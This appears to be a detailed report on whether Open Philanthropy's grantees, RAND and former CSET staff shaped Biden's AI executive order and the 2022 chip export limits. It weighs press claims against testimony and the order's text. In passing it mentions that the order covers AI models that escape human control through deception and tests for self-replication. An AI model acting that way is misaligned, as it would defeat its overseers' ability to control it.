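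The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* responds that technology companies spend far more to limit regulation than safety groups spend to promote it. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, which supports the general point. But that total covered all their lobbying, not just AI, and a fellow in a senator's office may well have more influence than an outside lobbyist.

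Besides covering Open Philanthropy, Bordelon had reported in early December 2023 on congressional AI staff whom Google, Microsoft and other technology companies helped to fund.

### Who objected

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems objected first. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the fixation on extinction was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She wanted policymakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright, and thought that licensing, which some Open Philanthropy grantees favoured, would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, likewise saw an agenda to control who could develop large language models.

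Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on different grounds. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. That rule doesn't depend on which AI risks are real, and it would also stop technology companies from paying for fellows who work on technology.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, put the dispute in the context of effective altruism's whole budget in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year. She counted half a billion dollars from the movement's funders, mainly Open Philanthropy, for work on existential risk from AI since 2014, and none of it for problems such as bias or job losses. The total shows the funders' priorities, but it includes spending unrelated to Washington.

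On the left, Naked Capitalism offered a financial explanation, which it credited to an unnamed "surveillance state insider". It said investors had realised that anyone with enough computing power could build AI, and were spreading panic so that only large companies would be allowed to. This theory fits Open Philanthropy's history badly, because the foundation began funding AI safety in 2015, years before there was much of a market to protect.

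Five months before Bordelon's first article, the socialist magazine Jacobin had published a separate accusation. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued from public documents that people worried about the far future had been key players in the October 2022 controls on chip exports. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) named CSET as the think tank that seemed to have directed the controls, and the same writer repeated the argument in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*. If he is right, CSET had great influence, but not obviously in the direction Open Philanthropy intended, since the funder was worried about a race for technological superiority.

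Commentators on the right mostly disliked the regulation itself. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) accused Open Philanthropy's grantees of building a pipeline into the administration to impose by decree what Congress would not pass. It cited as an example a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy that would have let a new agency declare an emergency and seize the files of advanced models. The article also alleged "pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending over $50 million to elect him. American presidents commonly meet large donors, and the article did not identify anything Moskovitz got in return.

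This criticism continued after Biden left office. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The New American, also on the right, quoted Raji with approval, although she and the right wanted opposite things. Raji complained that talk of extinction was crowding out problems such as misinformation, while Cruz complained that the administration was using misinformation as an excuse to control speech, with RAND's help. Both could be right that one donor had too much access, but they can hardly both be right about how that access affected the agenda.

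VentureBeat did some reporting of its own, asking people outside the effective altruism movement for their views. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that large language models pose no existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw thoughtful concern mixed with "less grounded fear-mongering". Their companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so both men had commercial reasons to resist rules based on their rivals' concerns. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, said effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, but he also said that RAND was not set up to let anyone push an ideology.

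### Criticism of the reporting

The most direct criticism came from Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he said the RAND story had a "conspiratorial tone" that made normal work sound improper. He said advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He has a point about the tone, since RAND has advised governments since the 1940s. But his answer leaves out the unusual arrangement in which a private donor was paying for some of the AI work and RAND's president was deciding how to use the money.

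VentureBeat's reporter came to a view closer to Bordelon's. She had just published an article on the theft of AI models that relied on a RAND report, without noticing that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report or that its authors had ties to effective altruism. She concluded that readers should have been told. Nevo wasn't surprised by the overlap, because until recently few people outside the movement had worked on AI security.

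Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that people in the Defense Department had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists got involved, and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Beall ran a company that sold AI education and testing to government, but said it took no philanthropic money.

Naked Capitalism found the October article important but frustrating, because it focused so much on who was connected to whom that it hardly addressed why. The article also gave little detail on the main economic argument. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, had said that licensing would burden the biggest AI companies most. In the passage that Naked Capitalism reproduces, Bordelon replied that many experts disagreed and quoted Venkatasubramanian, who said that limits on "risky" AI would give the leading companies an advantage.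 Neither claim can be judged without knowing which models would need a licence. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would not affect small firms unless they tried to build one.

The effective altruist blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, listed Politico's charge that the movement had "taken over Washington" among its achievements. He was partly joking, but critics could fairly reply that effective altruists can't claim influence in Washington as a success and also call reports of it a conspiracy theory.

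Some of the worst errors came from retellings of the story. The New American reported a $5.2 billion Open Philanthropy grant to the Center for AI Safety. It must have meant million, since $5.2 billion is more than Moskovitz and Tuna are known to have given to all causes by late 2025. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents", a stronger claim than even Cruz made. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

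### Six claims inside one charge

This coverage contains at least six claims, some much better supported than others. Readers could easily merge them into a single accusation, that a billionaire bought Biden's AI policy.

| Claim | What the press had | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The money was large | Public grant records | Each institution's total income, and its other money for AI |
| Grantees advised the government | Horizon's website, photographs, a recording, an unnamed researcher | Drafts, emails and the accounts of officials |
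| The policy matched the funder's aims | A likeness between the reporting requirements and Open Philanthropy's priorities | A comparison with the whole order, including parts the funder had not sought |
| The money caused the match | No direct evidence | Whether officials already held these views or heard them from others |
| The public was not told | Alstott's email, and RAND's unannounced help with the order | What each organisation published, and when |
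| AI companies gained | Financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | Who bore the cost of the rules, and who escaped other rules |

The fourth claim matters most and is the hardest to test. Open Philanthropy could have paid for advisers who wrote parts of the order without changing the outcome, if officials would have adopted the same rules anyway. Nevo made a version of this argument when he said that the order's provisions on protecting AI models were already in voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before his team's report. That means the report didn't inspire those provisions, but RAND's other staff still could have if they were advising the White House before the report came out.

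Lazzaro's word "covertly" is too strong for the funding, because Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon named its fellows. Those disclosures helped Bordelon write the October article. The word is fairer for some of the work. Alstott asked people to keep his licensing plan offline, and outsiders learned of RAND's part in Biden's executive order only after he had signed it.

The claim about companies also has two versions. Raji explicitly argued that OpenAI and Anthropic gain because licensing keeps competitors out. Critics quoted in several of the articles argued that the two companies gain because officials preoccupied with extinction neglect rules on privacy or copyright that would cost the companies money now. Raji's argument applies mainly to the licensing plan of Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley, because the AI executive order required developers to report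 to the government but not to get a licence. The second argument could apply to the order, but only if its drafters would otherwise have been tougher on present harms.

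## Did RAND shape the AI executive order?

RAND very probably shaped part of section 4 of the AI executive order, which covers safety and security. RAND's spokespeople have said that it made initial recommendations and gave the drafters technical analysis, and the order's reporting requirements closely resemble a proposal that Matheny made to Congress four months before Biden signed. Ted Cruz went further, claiming that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist behind the licensing plan, made to a Senate subcommittee. That claim is wrong on any strict reading, because most of the six appear in the order in a much weaker form and one does not appear at all. Nobody has published RAND's drafts, so it is impossible to say how much of the final wording was RAND's.

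### What section 4 required

The order has thirteen sections, and section 4 fills about eight of its 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The other sections cover subjects such as skilled immigration, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's use of AI.

Much of section 4 depends on a new legal term, "dual-use foundation model". The term covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last example is the order's clearest sign of a worry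 about future systems that many effective altruists share. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies report on these models. A company that was developing one, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, stored as files), and how the company protected them
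- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find ways to make a system behave dangerously.

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had already run on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Under a separate rule, anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

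Until Commerce wrote a better test, the order used computing power to determine which models and clusters it covered. Developers had to report on a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster was covered if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast connections between them, and could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

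These thresholds were high for 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) put 10^26 operations at several times the size of any AI system yet made, so the general threshold was meant for the next generation of models. In his letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that officials could now monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". The words "even considering developing" have some basis, since an intent to develop a model was enough for a company to be covered, but "all companies" leaves out the thresholds.

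The administration relied on the Defense Production Act to demand the reports. This 1950 law gives presidents power over industry for national defence, including power to collect information about what industry can produce. Biden used it here only to collect information. A developer had to tell the government what it was training and how the tests had gone, but it didn't need permission to train or release the model.

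The rules on cloud customers had a different legal basis, the president's emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. The order directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities. American customers were exempt. Cloud companies had no new duties until Commerce finalized the rules.

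The part on DNA synthesis deals with companies that make genetic material to order, which can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen and has a good reason for it. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework encouraging these checks. Federal agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Other suppliers could still ignore the framework, but they would lose those customers. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* says readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI, and notes that biological weapons also come up in the provisions on capability tests, company reports and the release of federal data.

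The order required only a public consultation and a report to the president on models whose weights anyone can download. It acknowledged their large benefits to innovation as well as their large security risks.

### What RAND contributed to the drafting

According to Cruz's letter, which relies on Bordelon's reporting, the "substantial" written drafts came from RAND's senior information scientist and other RAND staff. Alstott held that title. He had worked in Matheny's field of responsibility in the Biden White House, as an assistant director in the science office and a director at the National Security Council, and had earlier managed research programmes at IARPA. He and Matheny both joined RAND in 2022, as Liberty Nation noted. The order's drafters were therefore receiving advice from someone who had recently held a job like theirs and presumably knew some of them.

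RAND at first described its part only as providing initial recommendations. In September 2025, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" because policymakers had asked for it. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* includes the statement.

Matheny's recorded remark from October 2023 does not contradict the claim that he had "no role", because he reportedly said that RAND had assisted the White House, not that he had. But "no role" probably means only that he wrote none of the order's text himself, since he ran RAND, decided how to spend its discretionary money for this field, and had publicly proposed similar rules to Congress. RAND has not said whether he discussed the order with officials or with Alstott.

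RAND also said that officials had asked for its help, which looks like a reply to the unnamed researcher who had accused it of being the "initial recommender" of key provisions. Both could be right. For example, an official might have asked RAND how the government could track the largest training runs, and Alstott might have proposed requiring reports above a certain amount of computing power. RAND would then have been responding to a request and also the first to recommend the rule. The request makes the help more proper, since officials are entitled to consult whom they like, but it doesn't make the help less influential. Answering an open question probably affects a policy more than correcting a finished draft does.

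"Substantial written drafts" is also vague. It could mean legal text that officials copied or memos that they almost entirely rewrote. A lot of people must have worked on the order, which assigned tasks to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and many other departments. When the administration chose Elizabeth Kelly to run its AI Safety Institute, Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called her a "driving force" behind the order, according to The Washington Times (2024). Kelly had worked on financial regulation and technology at the National Economic Council. Reed was announcing her appointment and had good reason to praise her, but he was also one of the few people in a position to know what she had contributed.

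Some later accounts said RAND had influenced the whole order. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described it as "heavily shaped" by RAND. The available reporting supports that description only for section 4, and nobody has produced evidence that RAND worked on the parts about civil rights, workers or privacy.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the executive order. A year later, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations". His footnote cites the testimony and the whole order without identifying the matching provisions.

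| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) must report them, secure them, and know who is running very large computations on them | Required reports, at a higher threshold. Set no security standard. Told Commerce to propose customer checks, for foreigners only | Partial |
| Developers of models above roughly 10^26 operations must keep them secure during and after training | Required developers to report their security measures, at the same threshold. Set no minimum | Partial |
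| Independent assessors must review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report test results. Created no independent review and no power to stop a release | Weak |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems and solutions | Nothing comparable for AI developers | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | Created a voluntary framework that included customer checks, with a condition on federal research funding | Partial |
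| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | Put sequence screening in the same framework, with no set length | Fairly close |

Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means that the order dealt with the same subjects, and even then for only five of the six. The exception is the safe harbour. The closest provision in section 4 is for an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, whose members could advise on AI incidents, but it gave companies no legal protection if they admitted to a problem. Elsewhere, the order set up a programme to collect reports of clinical errors involving AI, but this covered only health care.

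The biggest difference concerns independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Under such a system, a company would have to satisfy the assessors before going ahead, which is close to licensing. Biden's order let the company decide whether to go ahead. It told the Energy Department to build its own tools for testing whether AI models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats, but it did not require developers to submit models for that testing.

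The cluster threshold was different too. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers then used for training. Alstott's 10,000 chips would do about 10^19, a tenth of the order's 10^20. They would still fall short at the lower precision at which the chip runs fastest. If RAND suggested the 10,000-chip threshold to the White House as well as to the Senate, officials raised it, which favoured cluster owners.

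However, the comparison may understate RAND's influence, because Alstott was talking to Congress. Congress can forbid companies to release unsafe models, while a president acting alone has to work within existing law. An adviser who wanted independent reviews might well ask senators to require them but draft only a reporting requirement for the White House. The order's weaker provisions are roughly what Alstott's recommendations would look like if limited to what the Defense Production Act allows.

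The dates also complicate Cruz's comparison. Drafting of the order must have been well advanced by 19 September. If Alstott was already helping with it, he may have known what it was likely to contain when he wrote his testimony. He could have been urging Congress to go further than a draft he had seen, in which case the draft order influenced the testimony and explains some of the resemblance. Cruz's comparison can't distinguish this from the influence he alleged.

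### Matheny's proposal of June 2023

Matheny's own testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023 is better evidence because it came earlier. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recommended five actions, and the last matches the order more closely than anything else in either testimony. He wanted companies to report the development or distribution of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order required reports on clusters, on training, and on who held the weights of trained models. Matheny gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold for training runs, and the order used the same figure.

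The order did not include his other proposed numbers. He suggested reports for clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, a threshold about a hundred times lower in computing power than the order's. He also suggested a threshold of 100 billion parameters for trained models, while the order's definition starts at tens of billions. When he spoke at the hearing, he mentioned only the 10^26 figure, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

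Matheny also wanted checks on cloud customers, but he proposed that the government require them through its own contracts with cloud companies. Those checks would have covered all customers who trained large models, while the order used emergency powers and covered only foreign customers. He also proposed using federal contracts to require AI developers to secure themselves against theft, whereas the order made developers describe whatever security they had.

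The rest of his list fared worse:

- He asked for ambitious research on safety evaluation, on AI agents that keep to a set of values, and on controls built into chips. The order had NIST and the Energy Department work on evaluation, and section 4 contains nothing on the other two.
- He asked for prize competitions in AI safety, and section 4 has none.
- He wanted developers to assess risks before training and run red-team tests before deployment. The order collected test results but did not say that a company must pass a test, or even run one, before release.
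- He wanted NIST to have the resources it needed. The order gave NIST a great deal of new work, and a president can't appropriate money to pay for it.

One of the five recommendations closely matches the order, and the others match loosely or not at all. But the close match is with the reporting requirements, the part of the order that critics most often attributed to RAND. Matheny had set these out in public four months before the signing, so White House staff could have taken the idea from the hearing record without a private draft from RAND. His ideas could therefore be in the order even if, as RAND stated, he had "no role" in crafting it.

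The figure of 10^26 is the most distinctive detail that the two testimonies share with the order, but it is less distinctive than it looks. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the computing power used to train the largest existing models would probably have chosen it, and some people who wrote about catastrophic risk had already suggested it as a ceiling on training. Still, it was not the only sensible choice, and the European Union later used 10^25 in its AI law.

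Neither man's written testimony proposed the lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The threshold fits RAND's concerns, since Alstott warned the Senate that AI could let a single attacker cause a pandemic, but its origin is unknown. Neither man mentioned the Defense Production Act, which made the reporting requirements legally possible. The idea of using it may have come from government lawyers or from RAND drafts that have not been made public.

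### Muehlhauser's list and the absence of licensing

If the order reflected Open Philanthropy's wishes, it should resemble the proposals in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), the best guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted. In this post, published on Open Philanthropy's website on 17 April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser listed measures that he thought would reduce existential risk from AI. He wrote that these were his own tentative opinions and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas was original to him, and that further analysis might show some of them to be harmful. The disclaimer deserves some weight, but he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, so his opinions mattered to anyone who wanted a grant.

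The order included parts of four of his twelve ideas, in each case the part that gave the government information but not the part that gave it control. The four ideas were for the government to track advanced chips and license large clusters, track and license frontier model development, set strict security requirements for frontier models, and require safety tests with an independent auditor.

Two more of Muehlhauser's ideas loosely resemble parts of the order. He wanted money for research on AI alignment (making systems do what their developers intend), on how models work, and on how to evaluate them. The order supported some work on evaluation. He also wanted research on defensive information security, to stop dangerous models from spreading. The order started pilot projects that used AI to find flaws in government software, which is related but has a different purpose.

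The order left out the remaining six:

- export controls on frontier models
- mandatory security features on advanced chips
- an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety
- incident reports from AI developers
- clearer liability for harm
- a way to shut down large clusters quickly.

Some of the order also went against his preferences. He guessed that a national research cloud, which gives academics and small firms access to computing power, would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models. The order directed the National Science Foundation to pilot one. He was unsure about expanding skilled immigration, and the order has several pages on attracting AI workers from abroad.

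Liberty Nation repeated a claim that the reporting requirements nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's "privacy priorities". It presumably meant policy priorities, since it was the critics who wanted officials to work on privacy. If so, "nearly duplicated" is an exaggeration. The reporting requirements overlap with Muehlhauser's list, but the order fell short of most of what the list proposed.

Alstott's recommendations resemble Muehlhauser's more closely than the order resembles either set. All four of his recommendations on AI itself have a counterpart on Muehlhauser's list from five months earlier, though the safe harbour is only a loose match for the antitrust exemption. His two on gene synthesis have none. Alstott did not necessarily take his ideas from the funder. He emailed his licensing plan to the Omidyar Network two days after Muehlhauser's post appeared, and he can hardly have written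 such a detailed plan in that time. Muehlhauser mentioned that experts had begun drafting the details of most of his twelve ideas, and Alstott may have been one of those experts. The two seem to have belonged to a small group that was already exchanging proposals, which would make it hard to tell whether any one idea came from the funder or the grantee.

The executive order does not include licensing, which is the strongest textual evidence that this group did not get its way. Alstott had worked out a licensing plan and shown it to congressional staff, Muehlhauser had publicly endorsed licensing, and Blumenthal and Hawley supported it in the Senate.

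A licence to develop AI inside the United States would normally need a new law, which may explain why Biden didn't require one. But export controls, which were first on Muehlhauser's list, let the Commerce Department require a licence without going to Congress, and the administration chose not to use them in the order. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, but used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the effect as a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other AI companies. So officials in 2023 probably had some legal room to go further. Either they did not want to or they judged the politics too difficult, and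 in both cases they were making their own decisions about what RAND and others had proposed.

### Other sources of the same ideas

A resemblance between RAND's proposals and the order is evidence of influence only to the extent that the order would have looked different without RAND. To use invented numbers, suppose the order had a 90 per cent chance of requiring red-team results if RAND was advising on it, and a 60 per cent chance if RAND wasn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that RAND had influenced the order should raise that only to 60 per cent after seeing the requirement. A match on a popular idea is therefore very weak evidence of influence.

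Fox News quoted a sentence from the order's first section as evidence that the order mirrored the goals of effective altruists. The sentence was about how the benefits of AI depend on "mitigating its substantial risks". This is an extremely weak match, because almost any government could have written that sentence about almost any technology.

Such matches arise easily. At the June hearing, Shahin Farshchi, an investor at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, urged the same committee to fund the National AI Research Resource, and four months later the order launched a pilot of it. Congress had started planning the resource in 2020, so Farshchi and the White House were probably both supporting an existing project, but Cruz's method would lead to the conclusion that Lux Capital shaped the order.

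The rules on cloud customers also build on an earlier order, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order cites it, borrows its definitions, and adds a requirement to report large AI training runs. RAND's testimonies may have suggested that addition. Biden's order follows Trump's in covering only foreigners, which departs from what both RAND witnesses had asked for.

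**DNA synthesis.** The government had published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and the AI order told officials to incorporate existing guidance. So RAND did not originate the idea of screening, but it may have helped put the idea into an order about AI, where it was less expected. On 8 March 2023, before Open Philanthropy's first gift, Matheny (2023) warned the Senate Homeland Security Committee that AI could help people design advanced biological weapons. This is some evidence that the money was not the reason for his view, although he had known the funder for years by then.

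The case for a source other than RAND is strongest for the order's safety tests. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to run internal and external red-team tests, share information about risks with the government, and protect the weights of unreleased models. The commitments list what the tests should look for: help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. The order's interim list of four dangers matches the first four almost exactly and leaves out bias. The drafters very likely based this list on the companies' commitments, whatever RAND sent them.

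The commitments do not rule out RAND's influence, because RAND could have helped shape them too. Alstott's licensing plan was circulating in April, and Matheny testified a month before the companies made their promises, but there is no direct evidence that RAND influenced what they promised.

People outside Open Philanthropy's circle also asked for tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at Accenture and Twitter, spoke at the same hearing as Matheny. She called for red-team testing and independent audits, with legal protection for the testers, and said she was organising a very large public red-team exercise with White House support. The White House was therefore backing this kind of test before Matheny recommended it to the committee. Chowdhury also proposed a new government body to study AI without regulating it, which fairly describes the AI Safety Institute that NIST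 set up soon after Biden signed the order.

By September, some of RAND's proposals had become commonplace in Congress. In the record of Alstott's hearing, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Mitt Romney lists ideas he had heard before any witness spoke. They include a trial period in which experts would test new AI models before release, and a system for tracking where powerful chips go. Romney's remarks show that these ideas had reached the Senate before Alstott testified, but they are poor evidence that the ideas came from an independent source. Alstott's plan had reached congressional staff in the spring, and Horizon's fellows were working in several Senate offices. Two of that day's three witnesses, Alstott and Dewey Murdick of CSET, came from institutions that Open Philanthropy funded.

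The same difficulty affects much of the other evidence that these ideas were widespread. *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023), last updated that July, compiles proposals from many authors, but it appeared on a forum for effective altruists. In an annotated reading of the order published three days after the signing, the think tank CNAS (2023) said policymakers were paying more attention because of highly capable models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Officials could plausibly have wanted reports on large models for that reason, without RAND's prompting, but CNAS has also received grants from Open Philanthropy.

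The reporting requirements on computing power are the provisions hardest to trace to a source outside Open Philanthropy and its grantees. The companies' commitments included no duty to report computing clusters or planned training runs, and no threshold measured in operations. Chowdhury did not ask for these measures, but Matheny and Muehlhauser had publicly called for them months before the order. If RAND's drafts influenced the order, they most likely did so in section 4.2, which defines the largest models by the computing power used to train them and requires their developers to report before training is finished. That passage takes up about one page in the Federal Register.

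Later events suggest that an administration can adopt similar policies without sympathy for the people who first proposed them. By May 2026 the Trump administration was embracing safety evaluations it had once opposed. Fortune (2026) linked the change to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and quoted Chowdhury calling it a "180". Trump signed his own order on advanced models that June. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and it also stops short of formal licensing. Trump's officials had spent years attacking effective altruists, but adopted part of the same programme once a model alarmed them. This makes it more plausible that Biden's staff would eventually have required some kind of report on the largest models without RAND's help. It is weaker evidence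 that they would have done so by October 2023, before any model had caused comparable alarm, and RAND may have mattered most for the order's timing and details.

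## What did people from CSET do in the Biden White House?

Former CSET staff did much of the work on the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, probably the most consequential technology policy of Biden's term. They held government posts, while RAND's researchers advised on the AI executive order from outside. There is good evidence that the former CSET staff shaped the chip limits, but much less that Open Philanthropy's money determined which policies they wanted, and the limits went further than CSET's papers had recommended.

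### The people and their posts

At least four people from CSET had joined the White House staff by the end of 2021.

| Person | Role at CSET | Government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Three White House technology posts, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, from 2021 |
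| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow, then director of the CyberAI project | Director for technology and national security at the council, then White House special adviser on AI, between 2021 and 2025 |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security at the council. Also advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Commerce Secretary |

Matheny held his three posts at the same time. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) calls him the "go-to guy" for making sure the administration understood how new technology affected national security. Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan had titles in the same small part of the National Security Council, and Chhabra was the most senior of the three. CSET described his job as assessing America's competitive position in emerging technology. He still had that job on 30 September 2022,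 a week before the chip limits came out, when he spoke at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022).

Buchanan stayed in the White House longest, from 2021 to 2025 according to AbeBooks' author biography, *Ben Buchanan*. He had become special adviser on AI by December 2024, when he gave the talk in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

Khan was a council official and also the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. While he was at the council, ARLIS listed him as a visiting professor at the University of Maryland. He may therefore have been on loan to the government from Maryland rather than Georgetown, though ARLIS does not say who paid him.

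Think-tank staff often join new administrations. In January 2021, CNAS (2021) congratulated nine of its experts and alumni on their appointments, along with two board members, Kurt Campbell and Avril Haines. CSET was unusual because it was only two years old, got nearly all its money from one donor, and had several of its people go to work on the same narrow subject. A donor with views on that subject could hope for more influence through four colleagues in related jobs than through a larger number scattered across the government.

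### Who paid Ben Buchanan?

Georgetown loaned Buchanan to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his pay. Matheny assigned him to help write the administration's AI policies, according to documents on the loan that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in April 2026.

Under the arrangement in the documents, taxpayers paid Buchanan. Georgetown advanced about a month's salary at a time, and the government reimbursed it. If Georgetown had borne the cost itself, some of his pay would probably have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it would have been hard to answer the simplest version of the accusation, that a donor paid a White House adviser. CSET may have gained a little from the arrangement, since it could spend whatever it had been paying Buchanan on somebody else.

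The Act does not require reimbursement, and other assignments have been funded differently. The Washington Times (2022), citing a Politico investigation, reported that the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, funded more than two dozen jobs in the White House office that advises the president on science. The money for the salaries reportedly came from Schmidt Futures, the research and investment firm of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The following month, Senator Grassley (2023), a Republican, wrote to the office's head about possible conflicts of interest among assignees whom the federation paid. Matheny had been a deputy director of the same office. If those reports are right, the private donor who paid for these White House staff was Schmidt, not Open Philanthropy.

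In a law review article, Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this way of staffing agencies "governing by assignment" and note that legal scholars had largely overlooked it. That neglect may partly explain why the Buchanan documents looked more irregular than they were.

Even with reimbursement, Buchanan still had a tie to Georgetown and, through it, to CSET's funder. He did not go back and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins, but he may not have known in 2021 that he wouldn't return. Matheny, who had put together CSET's founding team, including Buchanan, also picked him for the White House. Senior officials often hire people they already know and trust, but Open Philanthropy's choice of Matheny in 2019 affected who was close at hand when the White House needed an AI specialist.

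Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had taken leave from his professorship to pursue two aims he had held throughout his career, keeping America ahead of China in AI and making AI safe. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

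The point about both presidents is a good response to any suggestion that the hiring route was improper or unique to Biden, but a weak one to people who object to the route itself, whoever is president. Buchanan's statement about whom he answered to also doesn't rule out that Open Philanthropy had simply backed people who agreed with it, a possibility the Examiner acknowledged.

### What CSET had recommended on chips

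The chip limits are the best test of how CSET's people used their positions, because several of them had written about such limits before joining the government.

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) concluded that China's chip production depended most on other countries for photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold advanced models, and ASML's best cost over $100 million each. Khan expected that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all stopped selling China such equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to chips with features of about 90 nanometres. Leading AI chips had features of 16 nanometres or less, and smaller features make chips faster and cheaper to run.

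Khan acknowledged that equipment makers would lose sales, some might move their operations abroad, and China might retaliate. He thanked several people for comments, including Jeff Alstott, who later wrote RAND's licensing plan.

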